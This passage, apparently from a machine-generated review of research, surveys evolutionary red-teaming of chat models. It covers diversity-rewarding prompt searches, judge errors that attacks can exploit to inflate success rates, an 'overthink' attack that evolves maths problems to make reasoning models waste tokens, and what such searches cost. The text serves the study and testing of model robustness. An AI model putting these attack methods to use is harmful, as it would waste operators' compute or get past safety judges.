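| Entailment, chain | 0.80 | 2 |
| No species | 0.60 | – |

The chain method looks better than the leader method, but ten runs are too few to be sure. Its estimated advantage was 0.050 with embeddings and 0.156 with entailment, and both 95% intervals include zero. The best 50 prompts became more alike during the search in every setup.

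The number of species was a poor guide to quality and variety. One setup ended with two species and still tied for the highest score, while the top prompts from the setup with 89 species weren't consistently more varied. The setups differed most clearly in the topics they covered. Among prompts scoring above 0.9, the chain method with embeddings had 21 species covering 20 topics. With entailment, it had 70 ungrouped prompts covering seven topics, and 34 of those prompts came from the same starting prompt.

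Sorokin and colleagues' search rewards variety directly. It keeps an archive of earlier tests, scores a new test higher the further it is from them, and regularly replaces weak tests with new ones. To measure variety, they sorted the failures from all methods into clusters and compared equal-sized samples. On average across five systems, failures from the ordinary evolutionary search covered 72% of the clusters, compared with 78% for the better of two searches that rewarded variety. Random testing also covered 78%, so the reward for variety mostly undid the narrowing caused by selection.

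But the varied search found more failures than random testing on most systems. On a BMW navigation assistant, it found an average of 147 failures in two hours, compared with 125 for random testing and 196 for the ordinary search.

### When the judge is wrong

A prompt can score well because the reply is bad or because the judge has made a mistake, and the search selects for both. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 50 tests of a model that gives only harmless replies have a 39% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and 1,000 tests are nearly certain to produce one.

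In an evolving population, one scoring mistake can also affect later generations. ToxSearch treats a prompt as elite if it scores at least 70% of the best score so far. If the best real score is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35. If the judge wrongly gives a harmless reply 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.63 and all the real successes lose their elite status. The misjudged prompt then becomes a parent, and the judge may make the same mistake with its children.

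*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,642 human labels. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The paper finds that many attacks inflate their success rates by exploiting the judges' errors. An attack can do this by sampling many replies and keeping those the judge flags as harmful, or by using the judge's score to improve its prompts.

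However, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most clear refusals, which are easy to judge, so the judges would probably do better on the full set of replies. It's also unclear how many of the labelled replies were false alarms, because 78% were harmless according to the paper's counts but 78% were harmful according to its percentages.

Perspective was a more reliable judge. Corbo and colleagues asked 30 psychologists and psychotherapists to rate replies from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). The average rose from 1.6 for replies to the starting questions to 4.5 for replies to the evolved prompts, which confirmed the increase in toxicity that Perspective had measured. Offensive wording may be easier to recognize than whether a reply gives harmful help.

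Using several judges helps show which cases are doubtful. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), a small study that rewrote 45 tasks until a weak model failed, used three judges and a fourth to settle disagreements. The three judges disagreed on 33% of the instruction-following tasks but on none of the reasoning tasks. Any two of them agreed 80% to 87% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the judges are reliable, because if one judge votes "fail" 97% of the time and another 90%, they will agree about 88% of the time by chance.

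A program can sometimes do part of the judging. For car controls, Sorokin and colleagues use one to compare the requested window, light and heating settings with the actual settings afterwards. A language model scores only how well the assistant's answer is worded, but a low score on wording alone counts as a failure.

### A goal that needs no judge

In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) search for problems that make reasoning models produce very long answers, which use up the operator's time and energy. Answer length is easy to count, so their search needs no judge.

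One genetic algorithm uses a language model only at the start, to split maths problems into premises and a final question. Crossover then exchanges premises or questions between problems, and mutation adds or removes a premise. The algorithm is called hierarchical because it works both across problems and within them. The individual sentences stay readable, but nothing in the search keeps the whole problem coherent.

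The fitness is a weighted sum of two z-scores, one for the length of the answer and one for the number of words that signal hesitation. Each z-score is the number of standard deviations above the average for that generation.

This creates a problem when the search picks its winner, because z-scores from different generations aren't comparable. Suppose answers in the first generation average 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a standard deviation of 100, and answers in the last average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000. On length alone, a 700-token answer in the first generation scores 2 and a 6,000-token answer in the last scores only 1. The published procedure returns the problem with the highest fitness from any generation, so it could choose the one with the 700-token answer. This doesn't affect the results below, which come from the last generation.

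Each search used ten problems and five generations. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens for problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The middle column is for problems from an existing set with premises missing:

| Model | Original problems | Premises missing | Evolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 355 | 4,323 | 8,817 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 3,618 | 7,184 | 13,007 |
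| GPT-o3 | 416 | 1,177 | 1,618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,889 | 8,043 | 12,147 |

Wang and colleagues highlight a 26.1-fold increase in answer length, but this compares the longest answers from DeepSeek-R1. Across all models and three sets of problems, average length rose by a factor of 1.3 to 25. Evolution accounts for only part of the increase on MATH, since leaving out premises had already made DeepSeek-R1's answers 12 times longer. A random search with the same number of queries would show how much selection adds.

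Problems evolved on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, also lengthened the answers of the four larger models. On simple arithmetic problems, answers were 2.3 to 8.1 times longer on average. These multiples depend heavily on the baseline. The paper gives DeepSeek-R1's normal answer length on this set as 685 tokens in the transfer test but 202 in the main test. With the lower figure, DeepSeek-R1's increase would be 12-fold instead of 3.6-fold.

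### What a search costs

These searches send fewer queries than the 2018 attack, which could send up to 4,960 per text, but each query takes much longer because the chat model has to write a whole reply.

| Search | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EvoTox | 50 | About 10 seconds per reply |
| Sorokin and colleagues | About 900 | 2 hours |
| Shelar and Desell, with species | 2,000 | 18–22 hours on one A100 graphics card |
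| Wang and colleagues | About 60 | Not given |

EvoTox spends most of its time generating replies. Perspective scores each one in about 0.1 seconds, and the whole search takes 22% to 35% longer than sending the same number of ready-made prompts. A language model judge is slower, taking one to two seconds per verdict in tests by Sorokin and colleagues, and Khandelwal's panel needs three or four verdicts per reply. The number of verdicts also depends on how the judge compares prompts. *RainbowPlus* (2025) scores each prompt separately, so ten prompts need ten verdicts, while comparing every pair would need 45.

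A search for problems that draw overlong answers uses more tokens as it succeeds, because the attacker has to generate every long answer. If all 60 answers from DeepSeek-R1 were as long as the last generation's average on MATH, one search would produce about 529,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues think searching directly on an expensive commercial model often costs too much, so they also tried evolving the problems on a small one.

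The studies don't give a total cost in dollars, but money limited what they could test. Sorokin and colleagues ran more than a million tests over 48 days of computing time and left Claude and Gemini models out of their safety tests because of the budget. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (2025) includes cost in its search by looking for sets of text changes that cause many failures while using few tokens.
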